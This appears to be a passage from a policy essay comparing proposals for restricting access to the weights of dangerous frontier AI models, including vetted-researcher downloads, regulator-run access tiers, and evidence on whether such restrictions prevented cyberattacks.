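Özcan and colleagues propose that most models could stay open to everyone, but if a model exceeded a safety threshold and had clear scientific benefits, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights. They borrow the idea from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give trusted researchers access and require them to keep the data secure. For less sensitive work, people could use the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

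Researchers who had the weights would not depend on the developer's continued goodwill. But one leak would permanently undo the restriction, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Özcan and colleagues hope for safeguards that survive tampering, but say current methods are at an early stage. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

A breach of a medical database mainly harms the people whose records it contains, but leaked weights could help attackers anywhere, so the same vetting carries a greater risk. Verified downloads therefore make sense for models whose theft would be tolerable, but much less sense for a model like Mythos Preview.

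Toh and Jain would keep the most dangerous weights on the developer's machines and have public bodies set the terms of access. Their system has three tiers:

1. **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited models, which anyone may download and use anonymously.
2. **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and business, with more registration and monitoring as the models become more capable.
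3. **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the strongest systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with records of who used them and for what.

A regulator would give each system four ratings from 1 to 3, for its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>consequences</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

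A developer therefore cannot get a powerful hacking agent into the lowest tier by calling it educational. But the rule could also put an agent with modest skills in the same tier as a model that can attack a power grid. For example, an agent that orders office supplies and has authority to work unsupervised for days might rate 1 or 2 on everything except autonomy, but a 3 on autonomy would be enough to put it in that tier. Many useful business agents work this way, so a regulator would need exceptions or a less rigid formula.

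The top tier resembles Glasswing, except that a regulator would set the conditions. This would answer the complaint that private companies choose whose systems to protect, but only if the regulator published its criteria and had enough expert staff. The United States would currently struggle to provide that staff because CAISSI is so small.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball objects to licensing more generally. He doubts that one body could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology, and expects both the industry and its opponents to put pressure on it. He would rather have private organisations do much of the verifying of safety claims. This objection would apply less to Toh and Jain's proposal if separate bodies handled cybersecurity and biology, but the companies would still have a strong interest in influencing those bodies.

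The main weakness of regulator-run tiers is that they apply only within the regulator's jurisdiction. Toh and Jain admit that some developers elsewhere will publish the weights of strong models anyway, and they call for regulators to coordinate internationally. Without this coordination, a defender in a strict country could be waiting for approval while an attacker downloads a comparable model released in a lenient one.

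### Whether any attacks were prevented

There is no public measure of how many attacks the restrictions prevented. The closest figure comes from VulnCheck, which found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws. Attackers had exploited two of these flaws by November. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. But the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws in time, and some attacks may not have been discovered yet.

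Knowing how often outsiders find the same flaws would help to separate these explanations. The more often they do, the more each early repair was worth. If they rarely do, finding the flaws first protected few people, and reporting them may even have drawn attention to them. VulnCheck, which had warned that other people would find flaws left waiting too long, counts more than 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, compared with two in September. Rediscovery therefore seems common, but some duplicates may be repeated reports from Anthropic's own scans. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many flaws someone else had already reported, and when.

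Developers' records of blocked requests don't measure how much misuse the restrictions prevented, because most blocked requests are probably harmless and a criminal refused by one model can try another.

Comparing organisations would be more informative. Anthropic gave some access in April and others in June, while many similar ones never got it. Researchers could compare how often intruders broke into each group through flaws that a Mythos-class model can find. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, and attackers may also prefer such targets. It would also require victims to disclose break-ins and partners to disclose when they installed their fixes, which few companies do voluntarily.
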